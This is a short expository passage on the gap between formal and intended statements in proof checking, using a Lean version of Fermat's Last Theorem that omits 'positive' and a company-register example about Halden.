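Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose someone formalises the theorem in Lean but forgets the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and n = 3 satisfy the equation. Lean's proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the formal statement is false, although the theorem is true. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one to notice the missing condition.

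The same problem would arise if a developer formalised the sentence about Halden. The program could take a company register as its axioms and prove that Anna Berg is the chief executive. The proof would be valid even if the register were out of date or listed a different company called Halden.
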